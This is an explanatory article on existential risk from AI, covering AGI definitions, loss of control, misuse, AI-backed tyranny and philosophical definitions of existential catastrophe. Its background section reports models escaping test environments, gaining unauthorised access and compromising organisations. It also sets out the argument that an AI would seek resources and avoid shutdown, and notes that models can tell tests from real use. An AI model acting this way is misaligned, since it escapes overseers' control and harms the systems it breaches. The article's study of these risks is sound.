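# Existential risk from AI: what the term means, how much research addresses it, and what company safety teams do

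## Background: the claim that a grave risk gets little attention

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently prevent humanity from achieving most of its potential. The concern is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Those who warn about AI usually claim both that the danger is existential, which is a stronger claim than that AI will do great harm, and that few people work on reducing it.

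### AGI and the companies that say they are building it

AGI has no generally agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it more loosely, as systems "generally smarter than humans". A system that beat every mathematician but could not run a warehouse might meet the looser definition but not the stricter one.

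The loose meaning of "AGI" led to a public dispute in September 2026. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of an "AGI era". AI researchers objected, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. Huang had a commercial interest in praising Astra, since OpenAI trained it on Nvidia's hardware. Whatever the systems are called, the risk depends on what they can do, in particular whether they can work for long stretches without supervision and help to build their own successors.

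Several frontier companies (those whose models are among the most capable) say openly that they aim to build AGI. Keep the Future Human, a campaign site, has collected statements by their leaders. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described a long-term vision of building general intelligence and making it widely available. Elon Musk said the goal of his company xAI was to build "a good AGI". The Chinese company Zhipu AI described its work on video generation as a pathway to AGI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, dislikes the term and uses "powerful AI" to mean much the same thing.

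### How AI could end or cripple civilisation

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry that people could either lose control of very powerful AI or turn it into a weapon. Other writers fear that a small group could seize power, a risk distinct enough to need separate treatment.

The argument about loss of control starts with how developers build AI systems. They adjust billions of internal numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in situations that training did not cover. So a capable system might pursue an aim that its developers never intended. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the system is switched off, so the system would have a reason to acquire resources and avoid being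 switched off. If it were also better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, they might notice too late to correct it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*).

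Some early steps in this argument now have evidence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's models compromised at least three organisations. These incidents show that models can act outside the limits their developers set and can hack well enough to do damage. The later steps, in which a system resists correction permanently and on a global scale, remain an extrapolation.

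An AI that does what its user asks can still be dangerous if the user wants to kill people. Making a biological or chemical weapon takes expertise that few people have, so a model that supplied it would enable more people to try. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This shows that the companies took the possibility seriously, but not how much help a novice would really get. Even an attack that killed a great many people might not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could still recover.

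The third danger is that a few people use AI to take power and keep it. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police, officials and engineers, who may refuse orders. AI that could do their work would remove that check. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others than about extinction. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The company's newer principles, from April 2026, focus less on AGI and more on questions of power, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). OpenAI now says its goal is to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as ..." (quoted in Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*). Wide access would make it harder for a few people to monopolize power, but it would also give dangerous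 abilities to more people who might misuse them.

Two common lists of AI risks have no separate category for a small group seizing power. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts the pathways to harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A reader looking for research on AI-backed tyranny therefore has to search under several categories. The public seems to worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of American adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

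### Alignment, and two meanings of "AI safety research"

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking, which is the hard part. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment than it used to be. The difficulty is not new, and critics quoted by KPBS (2025) argue that the same advances in machine learning that produced ChatGPT have made alignment harder.

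Solving alignment would deal with loss of control but might make misuse worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma, because misaligned AGI threatens to disempower humanity, while aligned AGI would serve people who mean to do catastrophic harm. It also argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. Developers can partly address this by training a model to refuse such users, testing it for dangerous abilities and restricting access if it has them. But the model then obeys whoever controls its training, which again raises the concern about power in few hands.

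Alignment is one part of AI safety research. In the broad sense, AI safety research covers all work on making AI reliable, fair, secure or harmless, and in the narrow sense only work aimed at loss of control, deception by AI systems, dangerous capabilities and other routes to catastrophe. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, counts as safety research only in the broad sense. It describes how to identify machine-written text by making a model favour certain words in a pattern that a computer can detect but a reader will not notice. This is useful against cheating and spam, but it would not help anyone keep control of a system more capable than its developers.

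The distinction affects how a company is judged. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies and gave separate marks for "current harms" and "existential safety". The first heading includes privacy and watermarking, and the second includes technical safety research and plans for keeping control of advanced systems.

| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
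|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| Meta | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The grades are best read as informed opinion, because they are averages of personal judgements and the institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had responded to the previous edition's results by complaining that many of the companies were pursuing superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) without a plan for managing it safely.

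Even a single publication can shift between the senses. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but they kept the title and sections on unreliable outputs and the labour market. The new edition therefore still covers more than the narrow sense does.

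### From a small circle to general debate

In the early 2000s only a handful of people studied the subject, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wider readership. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google to speak more freely about the dangers.

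On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) explained that the organisers kept the text short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction, does not describe how AI might cause it, and proposes no particular measure, so signing it committed a company to very little. It also covers only extinction, not outcomes in which people survive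 under a permanent tyranny.

Debate spread well beyond specialists in September 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had already signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, according to Ghaffary. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post was viewed 159 million times, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

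Politicians reacted within days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, called the situation an emergency. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

Opinion polls suggest that attention rose more sharply than belief. A poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023 found that 61% of Americans already believed AI threatens humanity's future. In late September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The questions differ, so the gap between the two figures means little. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison over time. Between 2023 and 2026, it reports, concern about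 AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Answers also depend heavily on wording. When an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked about a "high risk" of human extinction, only 33% of Americans saw one, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Sceptics have long suspected that talk of extinction is a form of advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful. That suspicion is reasonable when executives are about to float their company on the stock market. It explains Hubinger less well, because he gave much the same warning in a 2022 talk, before Anthropic's chatbot Claude existed. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues instead that the press treats people inside the industry as the natural experts and dismisses critics. That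 is a fair point about evidence, because a figure such as "above 10%" is one person's judgement, and neither Hubinger's job nor the size of the audience makes it a measurement.

### Why the second claim depends on what is counted

The claim that few people work on the problem is about how much effort goes into it, so it could stay true even if a warning about the problem got a hundred million views. Coxon's warning reached more people than most safety papers ever will, but his job was to make models more capable, so a count of safety researchers would not have included him before or after he resigned.

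The answer then depends on how broadly safety research is defined. Kirchenbauer's watermark counts only under a broad definition. Other cases are harder to classify. An engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions is doing alignment work by the usual definition, but also ordinary product development that the company would pay for even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. If *Misalignment or misuse?* is right, some of that work reduces one danger while increasing another, yet a simple tally would count it entirely as a gain.

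Estimates of how much attention the risk gets can also depend on whether they count papers, people, money or computing power. A company may employ many safety researchers who publish little, or publish a lot of safety research while giving its researchers little computing power for experiments. Headcounts are also difficult, for example because some people do safety work for only part of the week.

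Finally, whether safety researchers are "few" depends on the comparison. Headcounts can show whether they are few compared with the staff who make models more capable. It is harder to tell whether they are too few given the danger, because that depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how much would be lost in it, and whether more researchers would make it less likely.

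## How to decide whether an outcome counts as existential

An existential outcome need not kill anyone, and even a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people may not count as one. Writers have defined "existential" in several ways since 2002, so two people who seem to disagree about how likely an existential catastrophe is may only be thinking of different outcomes.

An existential risk is the possibility of an existential catastrophe, the event that destroys humanity's potential, but the two terms are sometimes confused. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives an example from pandemic research, in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in 10,000 chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this means that 9,999 out of 10,000 such pandemics would have no chance of ending humanity,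 which is implausible. They presumably meant that one in 10,000 would end humanity.

### From extinction to lost potential

The simplest definition counts only human extinction. It is easy to understand, but it can misidentify when the catastrophe happens. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though humanity lost its chance of a better future thousands of years earlier and some disaster was bound to kill everyone eventually.

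Extinction alone is also too broad a test. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the physics of the universe will eventually end even the most successful civilisation, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early.

The term comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A stable world government that forever prevented most of what a good future might contain would be terminal, even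 if it killed nobody.

In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom revised the wording to cover "premature" extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes extinction after a civilisation has had a full history. "Desirable" makes clear that technical progress is not enough, because a tyranny may have excellent technology. Bostrom also set out four classes of existential risk based on technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the control over nature that it could ever achieve.

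- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

An AI system with the wrong goals could cause more than one of these outcomes. In 2002 Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence twice, as a cause of sudden extinction and as a cause of a future with very little good in it.

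Bostrom's wording requires a permanent loss, but people living through a disaster cannot be sure that it is permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since people would have the same reasons to avoid it as they have to avoid existential catastrophes. But the label looks odd if humanity does escape. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", which makes the loss a matter of degree. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

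Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, returned to a shorter wording, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He groups the catastrophes by what becomes locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but has little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he deliberately leaves the threshold vague but includes cases where "some remote chance of recovery" remains, provided that most of humanity's potential is gone.

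All these definitions require a much worse outcome than "global catastrophic risk" does. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used that term loosely for anything that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. The harm thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are generally well below the existential level too. A warning about "catastrophic" AI risk may therefore not be about existential risk.

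### Two chances of escape, worked through

A numerical example shows where the definitions disagree. Let the expected value of humanity's future be 100 just before a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and let immediate, painless extinction, the baseline Greaves uses, be worth 0. Suppose that a future spent entirely under the regime is also worth 0, and that an escape would restore the full 100. Only the proportions matter.

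If the regime has a 1% chance of ending, the takeover reduces the expected value by 99, from 100 to 1 (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0). If the regime has a 50% chance of ending, the takeover reduces it by 50.

| Is the takeover an existential catastrophe? | Extinction only | Bostrom | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of ending; it never ends | No | Yes | Yes, 99 lost | Yes |
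| 1% chance of ending; humanity escapes | No | No, in hindsight | Yes, 99 lost and later regained | Yes, when it happens |
| 50% chance of ending; it never ends | No | Yes, in hindsight | Borderline, 50 lost | Not until hope has gone |
| 50% chance of ending; humanity escapes | No | No, in hindsight | Borderline, 50 lost and later regained | No |

In the 1% case, Cotton-Barratt and Ord can call the takeover a catastrophe on the day it happens, and they don't have to retract this if humanity later escapes. They count the escape as a separate "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. If the last hope of escape disappears instead, they count the drop in expected value from 1 to 0 as another existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the remaining expected value. This is a weakness of measuring losses as fractions, since losing the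 last hope removes only 1 unit and the takeover removed 99.

Whether the 50% case counts depends on what "a large fraction" means. Greaves thinks 90% is a natural choice and 50% is also reasonable. The takeover does not count at 90%, and it narrowly misses at 50% because Greaves requires the loss to be greater than the threshold. A regime with a 49% chance of ending would count at 50%. This difference should matter little, since either regime would be among the worst things that ever happened and the case for preventing it hardly changes.

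The loss also depends on how bad life is under the regime. If a future under it were worth 10 instead of 0, the expected value in the 1% case would be 10.9 and the loss would be 89.1, just under a 90% threshold. If the regime were so cruel that a future under it was worth −20, the loss would be 118.8, which is greater than the loss from extinction.

### Judged when, in what terms and on whose evidence

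Bostrom's verdict in the table depends on what actually happens, so it changes with hindsight. Greaves compares this approach with judging an event by what one could expect when it occurs. Judging by results has the odd consequence that helping someone across a road would count as an existential catastrophe if it affected who met whom and which children were born, until a century later one of them set up a permanent tyranny. Greaves does not think this would mislead anyone's decisions, since refusing to help might equally well have led to disaster. A more practical drawback is that while a tyranny still had any chance of ending, people could only say that it was probably an existential catastrophe, with a probability of 99% in the case above.

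"Potential" can also mean several things, and Greaves concludes that, properly understood, it amounts to expected value. Two other readings fail. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, a regime with a 1% chance of ending destroys none of it, because the best future remains possible. If potential means what humanity could expect if it acted as well as it could, the definition leaves out the reason permanent tyrannies are frightening, which is that people would not act that well.

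Expected value depends on probabilities, and people with different information will assign different ones. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and provokes a resistance movement. The public hopes to overthrow the regime, and only the dictators' inner circle knows that powerful AI has made it permanent. Suppose the public's evidence supports an 80% chance of liberation. On that evidence, the takeover lowered the future's expected value from 100 to 80, so it was not an existential catastrophe. On the inner circle's evidence, the expected value fell to 0, so the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Calling the event "a permanent takeover" would remove the disagreement, but the public does not know that this description is true.

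Now suppose the public finds out, and its estimate falls from 80 to 0. If one updates the probabilities on the news, which is called conditioning, the discovery itself looks like an existential catastrophe, although it only reveals damage that the takeover had already done. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence of. The discovery doesn't cause the regime to be permanent, so it leaves the expected value at 80, judged by the evidence people had beforehand. Philosophers call this second method counterfactual imaging.

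Another option is to use objective chances, as in "a fair coin has a one in two chance of landing heads". This gives the most natural answer in the case of the secret dictatorship, which is that the chance of recovery fell to almost nothing at the takeover, whatever anyone believed. But we then have to decide which theory to take the chances from, since physics, psychology and political science may give different ones.

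On the definition that Greaves favours, an existential catastrophe permanently removes a large share of the value that humanity's future could be expected to have. The part about the size of the loss can be written as a formula. An event C passes if

E(V) − E(V; C) > α × [E(V) − E(V; X)]

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future, E(V; C) is its expected value if event C happens, X is immediate, painless extinction, and α is the threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.9. Because the formula compares events with extinction, it picks out very bad events only if extinction would be very bad.

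Permanence is a separate condition from the size of the loss. Greaves explains it with a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people during this century, after which life returns to normal. The suffering might be as great a loss as extinction, but humanity's later prospects would be intact. Anyone who wants the term to cover only lasting damage has a reason to exclude this case.

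### Four questions to ask

The definitions agree on most outcomes, and a reader can classify an outcome without choosing between them by asking four questions.

1. Scope: does it affect humanity as a whole, including later generations? A disaster that ruins one country does not qualify unless its effects spread.
2. Permanence: how likely is recovery, and would whatever caused the harm still be there to prevent it? A recovery that takes centuries is still a recovery.
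3. Share of potential lost: how much of the future's expected value goes? It helps to try thresholds of both 50% and 90% and see whether the answer changes.
4. Whose potential: does only *Homo sapiens* count, or also beings that descend from people or that people build?

A loss can be permanent but affect far too small a share of humanity's potential to be an existential catastrophe. According to *The precipice*, the expansion of the universe carries galaxies beyond humanity's reach every year, so humanity permanently loses about one part in five billion of what it could have reached for each year it delays.

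#### A disaster that kills a billion people

Suppose a group uses AI to design a pathogen that kills a billion people, about one in eight of those alive. The harm is global, so whether it counts as existential depends on whether civilisation could recover. History gives some reason to expect that it would. In *existential risk and future of humanity* (2020), Ord recounts that the great plagues killed between 25% and 50% of the people in the regions they struck without causing a continent-wide collapse. Civilisation also survived the influenza of 1918, which killed between 3% and 6% of the world's population.

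If the pathogen created a 5% chance of permanent collapse, and humanity otherwise regained its former prospects, the future would still be worth 95 out of 100. The disaster would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. To pass even the 50% threshold, it would have to make permanent collapse more likely than not.

The plagues are imperfect evidence, though, because medieval farmers depended less on distant suppliers than people do now. Bostrom also notes that a society starting again might lack the easily mined resources that earlier societies used. A hostile AI system that had killed a billion people might still be operating and, unlike a plague, might deliberately prevent a recovery, so the same death toll could be one stage of an existential catastrophe.

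#### Extinction

If an AI system kills everyone and nothing of value follows, the outcome is existential on every definition in the table. It is global and permanent, and all expected value is lost, because extinction is the scale's zero point. There is no need to estimate the probability of recovery. Extinction is therefore the clearest example to use in an argument, even for people who think other outcomes are more likely.

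#### Replacement by AI successors

The answer is less clear if AI systems replace humanity and build their own civilisation. Bostrom and Ord both use "humanity" to mean more than our species. In passages quoted by Convergence Analysis, Bostrom writes that evolving or modifying ourselves into a different species need not be a catastrophe, and Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that people create. Greaves agrees that replacement by AI might not be an existential catastrophe, provided that the successors were intelligent and sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Even AI without feelings might leave a good future if it created many other beings with good lives.

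Much then depends on whether the successors could feel anything, which nobody knows how to establish. One of Ord's examples of a dystopia that people might choose is replacing ourselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable they are. If there were a 30% chance that the successors' future was worth 100 and a 70% chance that it was worth nothing, the expected loss would be 70%, which is above a threshold of 50% but below one of 90%.

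A reader who counts only human beings will call any replacement of humanity by AI systems existential. The impartial calculation also omits how the replacement happened, which almost everyone would care about. If AI systems killed eight billion people and then flourished, the outcome might not be an existential catastrophe on the broad reading, but it would still be the largest mass killing in history. "Human extinction" is the better term for this case because it describes what happened to people without judging their successors.

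#### Slow decline

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, the sudden takeover often pictured in discussions of AI, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. In the paper's imagined example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. None of these is existential alone. The danger comes from their interactions, as when economic distress makes people easier to manipulate.

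If such a collapse is unrecoverable, it passes the tests of scope, permanence and share. But it is doubtful that a system's fragility would make its collapse permanent. Kasirzadeh's examples of spreading failures, in financial markets and electrical grids, show that a small fault can bring down a large system. Markets and grids usually recover, though, so the examples do not show that a collapse of civilisation would be irreversible.

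Decline might also happen without a collapse. People could hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they had no way to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permanent disempowerment separately from extinction and irreversible collapse, and notes that it need not begin with an acute disaster. A definition based on a single event can miss this kind of decline. Suppose ten steps each unexpectedly remove a fifth of the value that remains. The future's expected value falls from 100 to 80, then to 64, and after ten steps to about 11. That is an 89% loss, even though no single step came near a 50% threshold.

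One way to deal with this is to compare the start of the decline with the end and treat everything between as one event. One of the definitions Greaves considers would allow this. Another way is to look for a point of no return. If an early step makes the rest nearly inevitable, most of the expected value is lost at that step, even if daily life has hardly changed. Ord dates a climate catastrophe in this way, to the time when disaster becomes locked in, which may be long before anyone suffers the full effects. This approach also explains how Ord can describe an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event" and still accept slow ones.

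### What a survey answer includes

Published probabilities of an "existential catastrophe" often combine several of these outcomes. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, mostly leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields, for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine respondents agreed to release their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

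The question behind the 25% figure was not limited to AI or to extinction, so the figure should not be reported as the chance that AI kills everyone. One respondent said that most of their estimate came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Respondents also meant different things by disempowerment. One counted a future as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived. Another would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone.

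Estimates of existential risk can depend heavily on which outcomes count as existential. Suppose a respondent sees an 8% chance of extinction with nothing of value afterwards, a 22% chance that people survive but permanently lose control to AI, and a 5% chance that a human dictator uses AI to rule the world forever. The respondent expects half of the futures in that 22% to be good.

| Question | Answer |
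|---|---|
| Will humanity go extinct? | 8% |
| Will it go extinct or permanently lose control to AI? | 30% |
| Will there be an existential catastrophe, including a permanent human dictatorship? | 24% |

The answer to the last question is 8 + 11 + 5, or 24. This person's answer changes with the question even though their beliefs stay the same. The real survey used only one wording, so its results can't be used to measure how much the wording affected respondents' answers. It is also unclear how respondents classified a permanent human dictatorship, which disempowers nearly everyone but leaves some people in charge. They did take that outcome seriously, since 43 of the 59 wanted the field to devote more resources to takeovers by people using AI.

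The sample also limits what the survey shows, because the organisers invited people who already worked on existential risk. A critic complained that they had favoured one school of thought within the field. The median describes that group's opinion and should not be taken as the view of AI researchers in general.

### Whether "potential" is too contested or too vague

Calling lost potential a catastrophe implies a view of what humanity ought to become. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom counts a future as an existential disaster if human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", so a peaceful world whose people stayed roughly as they are would qualify. Ord would also count an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which he compares to parents choosing not to educate their child. Many people would reject that comparison. In a comment on Convergence Analysis' article,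 the philosopher Émile Torres attacked the "radical utopianism" behind the usual definition and its "valuation of imaginary lives".

Ethical theories disagree even about how bad extinction would be. If the goodness of a future is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is an enormous loss because it prevents so many lives. On some "person-affecting" views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who are never born lose nothing. Extinction may also not count as bad under a theory that gives much more weight to suffering than to happiness. Bostrom also pointed out that if a desirable future must include most people alive today, even a smooth transition to a superb future eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because most of them would die before it came.

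The objection is sound, but it applies less to the outcomes people most fear from AI. On a person-affecting view, killing everyone now alive is still wrong, and on almost any view, so is a tyranny that makes most lives miserable forever. Greaves notes that people who do not think extinction is very bad are still likely to count a totalitarian takeover as existential. The disputed values matter more for stagnation and for AI successors. They also matter when someone argues that a tiny reduction in risk outweighs everything else because trillions of future lives depend on it.

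*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom should have recognised that the logic of genocide belongs with extinction, because those who commit genocide seek to remake the human condition permanently. Bostrom does place genocide among local risks, though he also warns that an endurable risk may be neither acceptable nor minor. His categories describe whether humanity as a whole could recover, and they are a poor guide to how wrong an act is. The criticism is fair against anyone who uses "not existential" to mean "not urgent".

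Vagueness is a separate problem. Ord declines to set a threshold, and Greaves defends leaving it vague because the concept itself is vague. Everyday usage is even less precise. Bloom, Pace and colleagues' reference article for alignment researchers, *Existential risk*, describes such a risk as one with "astronomically large negative consequences for humanity" and gives extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples. Nobody can measure the expected value of the future, and the 100 in the calculations above is a device for comparing cases.

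A vague boundary between existential and other outcomes does little harm when people are classifying clear cases such as extinction or a recession. It does more harm in forecasting, because even in 2100 an observer could not confirm that a regime or a loss of control was permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means. Forecasters can be just as specific about other outcomes by naming an event that someone could check, such as one government controlling every country in 2100, though such an event only approximates what people care about.

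People can also give the category too much weight. Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense only if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless. Suppose instead that humanity can expect a future worth 40 out of 100 if it survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by ten percentage points would then add 4, while raising the value of survival from 40 to 60 could add up to 20. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, warns that values, institutions and distributions of power could become locked in during the coming century. A permanent, mediocre regime might never meet the definition of an existential catastrophe, but people would still have strong reasons to prevent it.

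## How to judge whether an AI-backed tyranny could be permanent

Permanent totalitarianism means worldwide rule by a regime that controls all of life and can prevent its own end. Like extinction, it would deprive every later generation of the chance to build something better, even if most people survived. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that 75% of Cambodians were still alive after three years under the Khmer Rouge, the totalitarian regime with the highest death rate. He still suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction.

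The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Anyone who claims that AI could make such a regime permanent therefore has to explain what ended the earlier ones and why the same things would not end one backed by AI.

### What ended past totalitarian regimes

Caplan uses "totalitarian" for governments that tried to remake human behaviour, such as those of Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China. By the estimates he cites, these three killed about 110 million civilians. Ordinary authoritarian governments are less ambitious and have lasted longer.

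Caplan starts from a passage in George Orwell's *1984*, which lists four ways for a ruling group to fall: foreign conquest, popular revolt, the rise of a discontented middle group, and the rulers' loss of confidence in themselves. Conquest ended Nazi rule after less than thirteen years. Caplan sees no sign that anything else was about to end it, since Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. Revolt mattered much less than one might expect. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

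In the Soviet Union and China, change came from the top, after Stalin and Mao died. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let the party hear that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised its members. His successors stopped discussion of Stalin's tyranny, but as the party leadership aged, it became harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. In 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms led to larger changes, and the Soviet Union broke up six years later. In China, Deng Xiaoping won power after Mao's death in 1976 and turned a totalitarian state into an authoritarian one.

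Caplan thinks the new leaders moderated mainly because they could compare their country with others. Senior officials saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas. Eventually it falls so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves.

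A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better-run country to envy, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in *1984*, would be nearly as stable, although one of them might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits. There were few totalitarian regimes, and the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they count as about one observation. Nobody can test his claim that the Soviet leadership would have survived if it had considered only hardliners in 1985. History shows that mass suffering was not enough to bring these regimes down, so a future tyranny would not have to treat people well to last.

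### How AI could weaken each cause

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer, because after Stalin's death the Soviet authorities kept the population in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. In 2008 he expected that a future regime might find them with brain scans or genetic tests. A simpler solution is to use AI to reduce the number of officials the regime needs.

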